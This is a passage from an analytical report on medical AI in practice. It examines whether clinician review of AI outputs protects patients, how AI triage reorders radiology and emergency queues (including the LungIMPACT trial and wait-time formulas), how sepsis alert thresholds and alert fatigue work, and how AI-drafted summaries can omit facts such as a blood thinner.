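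Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics, and blames the shortage of such tests on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. That explains only part of the shortage, because a hospital can already run an AI silently on real records and compare its diagnoses with what happened to the patients. But silent tests can't show how well the AI takes a history, which requires talking to the patient.

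Payment and liability rules are still a serious obstacle. As epocrates notes, insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and liability law assumes that a human is supervising. The *JAMA* article treats these as problems to solve before 2030, and ALEC's bill would provide state-funded payment. A patient injured by an autonomous system today might struggle to find out who owed her compensation, though none of this counts against the claim that AI gives better care.

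Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a different problem in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Healthcare quality researchers distinguish structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Ranji writes that hospitals have learned from decades of quality improvement that better scores on processes don't necessarily mean better care. Some measures became widespread despite weak evidence that they helped anyone. Most studies comparing AI with doctors also measure processes, such as whether the system asked the right questions or followed the guideline.

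His example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model that advised clinicians improved their written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. Emanuel's group could fairly answer that the trial tested clinicians using AI, which they expect to do worse than AI alone. But most of their own evidence covers only diagnoses or plans. To meet Ranji's objection, they would need trials in which AI treats patients by itself and researchers count recoveries, complications and deaths. Case-by-case review is also a process, so its defenders need the same kind of evidence that it leaves patients better off.

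## The case that a doctor's sign-off is a weak safeguard

Some critics object to treating a doctor's signature as proof that an AI output is safe. They agree with Emanuel's group that doctors are often poor at checking AI, but they don't conclude that doctors should be removed from the process. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued this in the *BMJ* in May 2026. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues did so in June in *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* essay that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) excerpts for a global health network. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes a similar case in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025). The commentary by van de Sande and colleagues, which Duke Health summarises, lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge, time, authority and a practical way to intervene.

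Their shared argument is that review protects patients only when all four conditions are in place, and clinics often fail to provide them. A rule that requires review makes the doctor responsible for the result even when the doctor can't catch an error, so it can shift responsibility from the tool's maker to the doctor without making the patient safer.

### A flag the doctor doesn't believe

Toro-Tobon and colleagues begin with a routine appointment in which an endocrinologist (a specialist in hormones and glands) sees what looks like a benign cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. The table shows what can happen next.

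| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts the flag | Patient has a needless and possibly harmful biopsy | Biopsy finds the cancer |
| Doctor overrides the flag | Patient avoids the biopsy, but the doctor has to document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient | Diagnosis comes late, the patient may suffer harm and the doctor may be liable |

When a doctor wrongly accepts an AI tool's flag, most of the harm falls on the patient, but overriding a flag makes extra work for the doctor even when the override is right. Suppose a tool flags 100 cases as possible cancer, and the doctor disagrees with every flag and is right in 95 cases. Overriding all 100, at ten minutes each for the extra paperwork and explanation, takes nearly 17 hours and leaves five patients with a late diagnosis. Accepting all 100 leads to 95 needless biopsies, but nobody can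 accuse the doctor of missing a cancer.

Whether five earlier diagnoses justify 95 biopsies depends on how fast these cancers grow and how much harm the biopsies do. The doctor's hours and legal risk are irrelevant to that, but both push the doctor towards a biopsy. This is separate from automation bias, because even a doctor who was sure the flag was wrong would feel the pressure.

A record of how often the cysts flagged by the tool turn out to be cancer would help the endocrinologist, as would a colleague who could look at the scan that day. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* recommends that hospitals decide in advance how clinicians should resolve disagreements with AI and escalate uncertain outputs. Without such a plan, the endocrinologist has to decide alone.

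### The four conditions

The original commentary calls the conditions epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as interlocking, so having three doesn't make up for lacking the fourth. The endocrinologist has the authority to skip the biopsy and can do so by not ordering it, but may not know how the tool handles cysts or have time to find out. The nurse who couldn't move Anna's message up the inbox had the knowledge but not the means to act on it.

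Review needs all four conditions, so small gaps in each add up. If each condition held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41%. The failures probably occur together, since a clinic too rushed to allow time for review is also likely to have skipped the training. Some clinics may therefore meet all four conditions most of the time and others hardly ever.

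Atiku and colleagues argue that a reviewer's suitability depends on the task. A doctor may be well equipped to check a routine letter but not a premature baby's discharge summary, for which nurses and parents hold much of the relevant knowledge. They also distinguish authority over one output from authority over the system, since a doctor who can correct a wrong note may be unable to stop the tool from repeating the mistake. Their evidence comes from 64 Reddit threads, only seven of them about AI documentation or communication, so it can't show how common these problems are.

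### What a doctor can't see in a single case

Price attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of training, since many doctors qualified before medical schools taught anything about AI. He told Michigan Law that the university's hospital now has a programme to teach clinicians what to look for. But training helps less when the fault isn't visible in the case the doctor is reviewing.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment. A radiologist at another hospital who saw it misread a single X-ray would struggle to tell this flaw from an ordinary mistake.

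Makers often don't publish figures that would help a doctor judge an AI device's output. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites a study of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers reported performance by sex for fewer than one in three of them, and by age for under a quarter.

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI can amplify existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

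More careful sign-off by each doctor wouldn't reveal that a tool works less well for one group of patients. Suppose a risk alert misses 10% of cases in most patients but 20% among older women from one ethnic minority. A doctor who sees 20 such women with the disease in a year should expect four misses instead of two. But a tool that missed 10% of cases in every group would also miss four or more of the 20 in about 13% of years by chance, so the doctor couldn't conclude much from four misses, even if every one came to light. A hospital network with 1,000 such patients would expect 200 misses instead of 100, a difference that would be hard to overlook if somebody counted them.

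### How the burden reaches the doctor

Price describes national bodies that test and regulate AI, hospitals that test it locally, and clinicians who deal with the problems both miss. According to The Regulatory Review, he notes that under FDA guidance, tools should give clinicians enough information to "review the basis for each recommendation", which leaves much of the checking to them. Smaller hospitals often lack the staff to test a tool themselves, so they also rely on their clinicians.

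Regulators don't examine every tool, either. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that radiology software is regulated as a medical device, but hospitals often build their own unregulated risk scores for emergency departments, and general practices often use general-purpose generative AI that is not regulated for medical use. A doctor who reviews the output of an unregulated tool may be the first person outside the developer's team to test that tool.

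Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* says that human review has become "a crutch for manufacturers to defer risk" to users and to keep their products in a low regulatory class. It adds that makers often leave unclear whether doctors should rely on the output or first assess the patient independently. An independent assessment uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save, while relying on the output makes the review cursory. Hardian gives no figures for how many makers do this, and as a consultancy that advises device makers, it has an interest in encouraging them to seek approval for bolder claims.

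Patients may value a doctor's review more than the protection it gives them warrants. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. Yet it notes that endoscopists may be unable to inspect the data behind a tool, change its updates or detect a gradual fall in its performance.

### Oversight after the launch

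A tool can get worse without anyone changing it. Price's example is sepsis prediction, which became much less accurate in 2020 because the pandemic changed who was in hospital. He calls the existing ways of finding such problems "deeply inadequate".

Doctors seem to be more involved before a launch than after it. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinician oversight once the tool was in use. The paper's title overstates this finding, because the studies may not have covered what happened later, and doctors may have kept watch informally. But informal oversight can easily end when the doctor who took an interest changes jobs.

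Evans (2026) found that none of the frameworks for developers in a review of data-driven decision tools suggested involving health professionals in monitoring the tools after release. In Britain, *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps Into a Deployment-Derived AI Readiness Preimplementation* applied a checklist retrospectively to two AI deployments. Preparations for data governance and procurement were more complete at launch than staff training, local testing, or rules for monitoring and stopping the tool. Two deployments is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't check whether other assessors would have given the same scores.

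### What the critics would do instead

For the short term, Price proposes giving the doctor a clear and limited job. He told Michigan Law that explaining a result kindly and double-checking its accuracy are different tasks, and a doctor told only to "review" the output could reasonably do either. He also wants hospitals to monitor how well the human and the AI perform together. His later article cites a supporting analysis of safety reports to the FDA. Most reports concerned technical faults, but problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm a patient.

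Hospitals could also test how doctors and the tool perform together before launch. *From model failure to system harm* recommends checking how users respond to incorrect AI advice. For the thyroid tool, the hospital could give endocrinologists from ordinary clinics scans that include some deliberately wrong flags, with no more time than usual to review them. The paper also recommends monitoring the effects on later care, because a threshold that finds more disease can still make care worse if the extra referrals lengthen everyone's wait. The hospital would decide beforehand how long a delay should make it change the threshold or withdraw the tool.

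In the long term, Price wants regulators to evaluate some tools for use with little or no expert supervision, and experts to audit random samples afterwards. A tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work is of little use to a town without one if an ophthalmologist still has to check every answer. His proposal is close to the licensing plan that Bergman and Emanuel favour. But his argument rests on doctors being unavailable or ineffective as checkers, so it doesn't require AI to outperform a good specialist.

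Van de Sande and colleagues propose building the four conditions into every stage, from buying a tool to retiring it. A hospital might put review time into the rota, name someone who can switch the tool off, and refuse to buy software if its maker won't disclose how it performs on patients like the hospital's own.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want the organisations that design and deploy AI to bear more of the liability, and want community-owned bodies to have the power to suspend harmful systems. They would also treat AI output as one contribution to a clinical discussion. This fits poorly with their account of overworked clinicians, because discussing a case takes longer than signing it off. They warn that in many poorer countries it is unrealistic, and possibly dangerous, to assume that a clinician will always be available to oversee the AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues complain that responsibility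 has shifted from developers to doctors, which also suggests shifting some of it back.

### Is a weak check better than none?

Even an imperfect reviewer catches some errors. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, experts found four high-risk lesions that the AI had missed. However, these experts settled disagreements through a formal consensus process, which is very different from a tired doctor signing off at the end of the day.

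A rushed sign-off may still do slightly more good than harm on its own. A doctor who approves nearly everything will catch few errors but will also rarely overrule a correct answer. The critics' best reply is that other people may take less care because the doctor is there. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and the doctor catches 20 of them, leaving 80. If the maker relies on that review and releases a version that makes 130 errors, the doctor catches 26 and 104 remain, more than the 100 the better tool would make with no review. When a doctor catches a fifth of errors, any increase of more than 25% in the tool's errors outweighs the benefit of review. Hardian's account suggests that makers do rely on review, but it doesn't show that their tools are less accurate as a result.

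The proposed alternatives may also turn into paperwork. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* reports that 84% of healthcare organisations in a December 2025 survey had an AI governance committee, but *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* warns that oversight "can be convened without the capacity to intervene". In a small hospital with nobody else to perform them, new duties could also fall to the same doctors. There is little evidence that institutions do better after something goes wrong. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a research review, found no study evaluating accountability or redress after an AI error.

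These objections weaken the claim that institutional duties will work, but a hospital, unlike an individual doctor, can still compare thousands of cases and change or withdraw the tool. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest using reviewers' edits, overrides and acceptances as evidence of how a tool is performing. Atiku and colleagues would send clinicians' reports of recurring faults to a named person who must respond, and record how long the response took and what changed.

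An outsider could check whether a hospital had carried out duties like these. Suppose endocrinologists override 300 flags on apparent cysts, and follow-up finds no cancer in any of those patients. The true cancer rate among such flags is then probably below 1%, and someone should have adjusted the threshold or contacted the tool's maker. An inspector could check whether anyone did, but couldn't tell from a signature whether the doctor had looked at the scan.

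## Do sorting tools and risk alerts bring care sooner to those who need it?

Hospitals install sorting tools to get urgent cases to a radiologist sooner, so evaluations of these tools need to measure time as well as accuracy. A flag on Anna's X-ray might shorten her wait for the radiologist but not for a diagnosis, and it might make another patient wait longer.

### How a flag reorders the list

A sorting tool puts flagged scans ahead of unflagged ones and keeps each group in order of arrival. If a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one, the radiologist can finish the current scan first or interrupt it to read the flagged one.

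In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, who all work at the FDA, give formulas for the average wait from when a scan joins the list until someone opens it.

Suppose one radiologist takes 10 minutes a scan on average and is busy 80% of the time, so just under five scans arrive each hour, at random. The software flags 15% of them, and the radiologist always finishes the scan in hand. Let λ be the number of scans arriving per minute (0.08), *S* the average reading time, *V* the average of the squared reading time, and *f* the share of scans that the software flags. The average waits are then:

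Flagged scans: λ*V* / [2(1 − *f*λ*S*)]

Unflagged scans: λ*V* / [2(1 − *f*λ*S*)(1 − λ*S*)]

If reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which most scans are quick and a few take very long, *V* is twice the square of *S*, or 200. λ*V*/2 is then 8 minutes, the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one. The radiologist spends 12% of the day on flagged scans (*f*λ*S*) and 80% on all scans (λ*S*). Flagged scans therefore wait an average of 8 ÷ 0.88, or about 9 minutes, and the others wait 8 ÷ (0.88 × 0.2), or about 45 minutes. Without the software, the average wait for all scans would be 8 ÷ 0.2, or 40 minutes.

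| Average wait in minutes | No AI | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | All scans with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist busy 80% of the time | 40 | 9 | 45 | 40 |
| Radiologist busy 95% of the time | 190 | 11 | 222 | 190 |

The overall average wait doesn't change, because the radiologist still has to read every scan. Each flagged scan is read 31 minutes sooner, and each of the much more numerous unflagged scans is read about five and a half minutes later.

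Most people with the disease still benefit. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the software flagged 64 of the 70 diseased scans, along with 84 healthy ones. The average wait for a diseased scan would fall from 40 minutes to about 12. But the six diseased scans the software missed would wait longer than without it, by about half an hour each in the busier department. The 84 flagged healthy scans would be read before them.

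Lowering the threshold leaves fewer diseased scans unflagged, but those still unflagged wait longer. If the software flagged 40% of scans, flagged scans in the less busy department would wait 12 minutes and the rest would wait 59.

If radiologists interrupted their reading for every flagged scan, the wait for flagged scans would fall to just over a minute, and the wait for other scans would rise to about 47 minutes, including the time they are left partly read. The paper's equations 2 and 3 cover this case, although they appear in its section on radiologists who don't interrupt their reading.

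### Urgent conditions that no tool looks for

Most sorting tools look for one condition, and the FDA has cleared more than 87 of them. Mastrianni and colleagues used their model to examine how these tools affect patients with a different urgent condition. Their example was brain scans for three kinds of stroke: a blocked large artery, bleeding under the brain's outer covering (subdural haemorrhage) and bleeding in the space around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage). They assumed 30 minutes a scan and gave the simulated tools the average accuracy of FDA-cleared devices.

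When a tool flagged only blocked arteries, patients with a blocked artery waited less and those with subdural bleeding waited more. At the setting that most helped patients with blocked arteries, the average delay for those with subdural bleeding was under 15 minutes. When the researchers made the tool flag more cases, that delay grew to about 50 minutes. Patients with blocked arteries also lost some of their advantage, because more false alarms were prioritised alongside them.

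A tool for subdural bleeding largely solved this problem, since both groups then waited less than they would have without AI. But the researchers then added patients with subarachnoid bleeding, which neither tool was designed to detect. Those patients waited considerably longer than without AI, even though the researchers had ranked their condition as more urgent than subdural bleeding. Sorting the flagged scans by urgency didn't help them, because their scans stayed behind all the flagged ones either way. Only patients whose scans the subdural tool flagged by mistake moved up.

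The example is somewhat artificial because the bleeding detectors whose accuracy figures the researchers used look for any bleeding inside the skull, so a real one would probably catch many subarachnoid cases. The simulations also used a single radiologist, which makes both the gains and the delays as large as possible, and nobody has yet checked the multi-tool model against hospital data. But the delay arises whenever a tool reorders a list that includes patients with an urgent condition it isn't designed to detect, and few hospitals will have a tool for every urgent condition. A study that follows only the patients a tool is meant to find would not detect this delay.

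### The LungIMPACT trial

Queue models cover only the time until the radiologist opens the scan. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in England, followed patients from the X-ray to diagnosis and beyond. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) between July 2023 and December 2024.

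The researchers randomised days instead of patients. Every day, software called qXR marked up each X-ray, and the person reporting it could see the marks. On about half of the days, the software also flagged any X-ray it classed as abnormal on the reading list, so that staff could report it at once. The trial therefore compared the same software with and without reordering of the list.

| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without |
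|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the time to the report differed by more than chance could easily explain, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ significantly. (The 53 days to any CT exceeds the time to diagnosis because many people had a scan months later for another reason.) Of the 558 people with lung cancer, 269 had their X-ray on a prioritised day, enough for the trial to detect the ten-day improvement the researchers had planned for. The result is compatible with anything from a 17% shorter time to diagnosis to a 16% longer one, so sorting might still shorten or lengthen the wait by a few days.

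The fall from 47 to 34 hours covers all X-rays, flagged or not. This can fit the queue calculation, because reordering a list can lower the median wait without changing the average. Staff may also have put off work outside the trial to read the flagged films. A quarter of reports took longer than 93 hours on prioritised days and longer than 99 hours on other days, so there is little sign that prioritisation made films near the bottom of the list wait longer.

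### Why faster reports didn't bring faster diagnoses

Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days. If radiologists had reported every film instantly and nothing else had changed, diagnosis would have come only two days sooner. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in a statement from his London hospital trust, UCLH (2026), that "the NHS system simply could not respond at the same pace". He listed what follows the report: telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting where specialists discuss the case. England's national pathway calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 patients had a CT within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day.

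An earlier trial suggests that faster reporting can speed up diagnosis if the report comes before the patient goes home. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious films straight to a same-day CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Immediate reporting helps because Anna can walk to the scanner if she is still in the building, whereas after 34 hours she is at home and someone has to phone her and find her an appointment.

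LungIMPACT let staff review films immediately in both groups but didn't require it. Requiring it would have tested both the AI and a new way of running the clinic.

Interviews at the same five sites fit this explanation. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed radiologists, radiographers and other staff before and after the software arrived. One site already had 13 reporting radiographers and offered same-day CTs, so the software could add little. A radiologist at another site pointed out that giving one patient a same-day CT displaces somebody else's scan, and compared this to squeezing a balloon. The queue calculation also applies to the CT scanner, because moving Anna up its list makes others wait longer unless the hospital adds capacity.

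Patients in the study's focus groups said that delays often began before the X-ray, when a GP dismissed their symptoms. Tools that sort X-rays can't help with those earlier delays. Tools that sort messages might, since Anna's first delay came when a message about the blood in her tissue went unnoticed in an inbox.

LungIMPACT didn't compare AI with no AI, so it can't show whether the marks on the films helped staff find more cancers. Its results may not apply to a hospital with a backlog of several weeks, where moving up the list could save far more than 13 hours. It also tested only one product, and only on X-rays from general practice. Woznitza and colleagues advise against prioritising these patients' X-rays the way hospitals do now. They suggest instead that a flag could prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a ready-made set of follow-up tests.

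### The 53 cancers that the AI flagged and the report did not

The researchers also looked back at all 558 cancers and compared the AI's output with the radiologist's or radiographer's report. The table combines days with and without prioritisation.

| | AI marked the X-ray abnormal | AI marked it normal |
|---|---|---|
| Report abnormal | 450 cancers, diagnosed after a median of 38 days | 22 cancers, 50 days |
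| Report normal | 53 cancers, 106 days | 33 cancers, 177 days |

The 53 patients in the lower left waited nearly three times as long as those whose X-rays both the AI and the reporter marked as abnormal. Some might have been diagnosed earlier if the reporter had acted on the AI's flag. Radiologist Arjun Nair told UCLH that these cases interest the team most.

The researchers counted an X-ray as abnormal if the software marked any of 29 features, including an enlarged heart, so the mark may have had nothing to do with the tumour. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter definitely made an error, though they haven't finished examining the cases. The results therefore don't show that the AI found 53 cancers that people missed.

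The reporters also had good reason to doubt the software, which disagreed with the report on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found nothing that needed action in 21,511, or 81%. (The abstract's higher count of actionable cases, 6,750, includes 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.) Yet 57 cancers were later found among those 21,511 cases, so some tumours were probably too faint for an expert to see on the X-ray. Sending everyone with a disputed flag for a CT would find some cancers sooner but lengthen the queue for the scanner, which was already the bottleneck.

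### Triage in emergency departments

In an emergency department, a nurse decides how urgent each case is soon after the patient arrives. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, note that this decision usually relies on the clinician's judgment and the limited information available at first contact. Many US hospitals rank urgency on five levels, with 1 the most urgent.

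*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study with results from working departments, covers 170,723 visits to three departments in one US health system. It compares the 180 days before each department introduced a triage tool with 180 days afterwards. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate the risk of death or intensive care, emergency surgery and admission. Within seconds it recommends a triage level and shows the reasons in plain language. The nurse can choose a different level.

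After the departments started using the tool, the share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 24% to 35%, and the share in the middle level fell from 49% to 40%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes from just over five hours, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without adding staff or space.

The number of patients in the two most urgent levels hardly changed, at about 22,700 in each period. The tool seems to have helped mainly by identifying people who could go to a fast track, where staff treat minor cases without using a bed. That could free nurses and beds for sicker patients, but a shorter median stay doesn't show that a patient with a heart attack saw a doctor sooner. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one because other things may have changed between the two periods, which began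 at different sites between 2021 and 2023. Levin works for the company Danaher Diagnostics, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a study from Istanbul, reports much larger benefits. Boğa divided 18,000 patients equally between an AI system and two conventional triage methods. With the AI system, 4.4% of patients had complications, compared with 10.3% with the Manchester Triage System, which is widely used in Europe. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI system.

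These results are hard to trust. The paper describes the study as randomised in some places and observational in others, and gives a date for ethics approval seven months after the study ended. The study also excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, the group that is most important for triage to identify. A change in triage method alone seems unlikely to have more than halved complications among the remaining patients.

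It is easier to test whether a tool predicts accurately than whether it helps patients. At seven hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system, researchers compared a model's forecasts of who would need admission with those of more than 500 nurses, across nearly 50,000 visits. Adding the nurses' forecasts to the model's did not make it significantly more accurate, according to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. An early forecast lets a hospital start looking for a bed earlier, but the comparison didn't test whether patients got one sooner.

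### Sepsis alerts and the choice of threshold

Risk alerts raise a similar problem on the wards. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. Many hospitals therefore run software that monitors every inpatient's record for signs of sepsis.

Epic's current sepsis model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of sepsis. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold that each health system chooses.

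*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, at one threshold, a sepsis model flagged 82.4% of the patients who developed sepsis and 19.3% of those who didn't, and 11.4% of its flags were right. For every 1,000 hospital stays, those rates imply roughly the following:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 187 |
| No alert | 5 | 784 |

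Staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Suppose the hospital raised the threshold, so that the model caught 18 cases and gave 60 false alarms. Staff would assess 78 patients instead of 211, but the model would miss 11 cases instead of five. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many patients the staff can properly assess.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how sepsis is defined. Under two other definitions, fewer than 7% of the same model's flags were right. The alerts came a median of 3.4 hours before sepsis began, but a quarter came less than an hour before, leaving little time to act.

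### Why staff stop responding

About eight in nine of these alerts are false. A nurse who has checked 20 patients and found nothing has good reason to doubt the next alert, even though it may be real. Clinicians call the resulting tendency to ignore alerts "alert fatigue". Woznitza and colleagues worry about the same effect in radiology, where reading many false flags could make staff distrust the correct ones.

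Alert fatigue can lead staff to ignore most of the cases a model detects. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* quotes researchers who say that staff typically respond to only 6–45% of such alerts. If staff responded to 45% of the alerts in the table above, and were no better than chance at picking out the true ones, they would act on about 11 of the 29 cases of sepsis. At 6%, they would act on one or two.

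Epic's first sepsis model is the best-known example of a weak alert. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it had missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at their hospital while producing many alerts. That result is weak evidence about the model Epic sells now. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher between 82% and 92% of the time, depending on the health system. But it still produced many alerts, and most were false. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence some alerts.

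An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that a recent critical meta-analysis had relied largely on the company's first-generation models, and cited this newer study as independent validation. That is a fair defence of the model's accuracy, but the study also confirms the problem with false alarms.

### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of the alerts from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), a Johns Hopkins University tool for sepsis, and more than half of them within an hour, according to Freethink. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 clinicians at five sites used the system over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. Among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

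The studies compared patients whose alerts were answered quickly with patients whose alerts weren't, and these groups may have differed in other ways. For example, a well-staffed ward probably answers alerts faster and gives better care in general. Suchi Saria, the senior author of the studies, also founded the company that developed the system. In *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith nevertheless presents the system as a departure from years of AI sepsis tools with minimal results. The FDA has since cleared the system, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026).

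Stronger evidence comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabian hospitals (Arabi et al., *JAMA*, March 2025; summarised by Critical Care Reviews). Wards switched in random order from hidden alerts to visible ones. Patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The trial supports prompting staff to look for sepsis, but it doesn't show that a more complicated model would save more lives.

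A trial from June 2026 used AI later in the process. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) tested a language model that reads patients' records and quickly tells doctors whether their sepsis care met a national quality standard. Clinical Trials Arena reports that care met the standard 82.9% of the time with this feedback and 70.1% without it. The feedback had no significant effect on intensive care admissions or 30-day deaths. With only 301 patients, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on deaths, but the result also fits Ranji's warning that better process scores don't necessarily mean better care.

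### What changes for the doctor

A doctor who works from a sorted list no longer decides whom to see next. In breast screening, software can also help determine how many radiologists read each scan.

The flag may also affect the radiographer's decision. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that radiographers tended to side with the software when it flagged something, even when they suspected a false alarm, because they would be answerable for a missed cancer. Each cautious referral takes a CT appointment that another patient could have used. A radiographer looking at one film can't see the effect on other patients, so somebody has to watch the CT queue as well as the reading list.

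To protect patients at the bottom of the list, a hospital can set a maximum wait, after which an unflagged scan moves to the front whatever its score. It can also have a radiologist read a random sample of unflagged scans on the day they arrive, to find out how many urgent cases the software misses and which conditions they involve. Both measures take time from the flagged scans, and a department that is busy 95% of the time has little to spare.

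When software fails to flag a patient, the patient is somewhat safer on a ward than at home waiting for a scan to be read. If a sepsis alert fails to fire, a nurse will still come round to take the patient's temperature and may notice that something is wrong. Anna would have been at home waiting for a doctor to read her X-ray if the software had ranked it as unremarkable, and she would have been the person most likely to notice that she was getting worse.

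## Do doctors catch the errors in drafted replies, notes and summaries?

A false statement in a drafted letter is on the doctor's screen, unlike a missing fact or a patient whom software has left at the bottom of a list. To find either a false statement or an omission, the doctor has to compare the draft with its source, which is harder for some drafts than for others.

### How software makes each draft

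To draft a reply, a language model uses the patient's message and often part of the record. The doctor can quickly check a short reply against the message, but checking it against the record takes longer.

A doctor can check an ambient scribe's note against their own memory of the visit. But Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that a scribe can record only what people say aloud. If Anna's doctor feels a swollen gland in her neck but doesn't mention it, the draft won't include it.

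Summaries of a hospital stay have the longest sources. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Epic's tool at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. One model summarised each note in the record. Another combined these into a summary of each day and then identified what had changed from day to day. The final draft was based mostly on these summaries, so a fact left out at any step could be missing from it. If each of three steps kept 95% of the important facts, about 86% would remain. Small and colleagues write that this method often put events in the wrong order, and that newer models don't need it because they can take in more text at once.

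### A summary that leaves out a blood thinner

Suppose Anna's husband, who has dementia, goes into hospital with pneumonia. He also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and takes apixaban for it. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, which makes the blood clot less easily. On his fourth day he falls and hits his head. The doctor on call has never met him and reads an AI-written summary of his record.

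If the summary for a patient who takes apixaban wrongly lists warfarin, a different anticoagulant, the doctor still knows that the patient could bleed into his brain and will probably order a scan quickly. The doctor can also find the error by checking the record. But if the summary mentions neither drug, the doctor has no false entry to check, and might watch the patient overnight instead of scanning him, or treat his pain with ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely.

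A doctor can sometimes spot an omission from the rest of the summary. If it says the patient has atrial fibrillation but lists no anticoagulant, the doctor would expect one and might ask why there isn't one. If the summary leaves out the atrial fibrillation as well, only someone who knows the patient or rereads the record would notice. The patient may not remember what he takes, and nobody has shown the summary to Anna, who would know.

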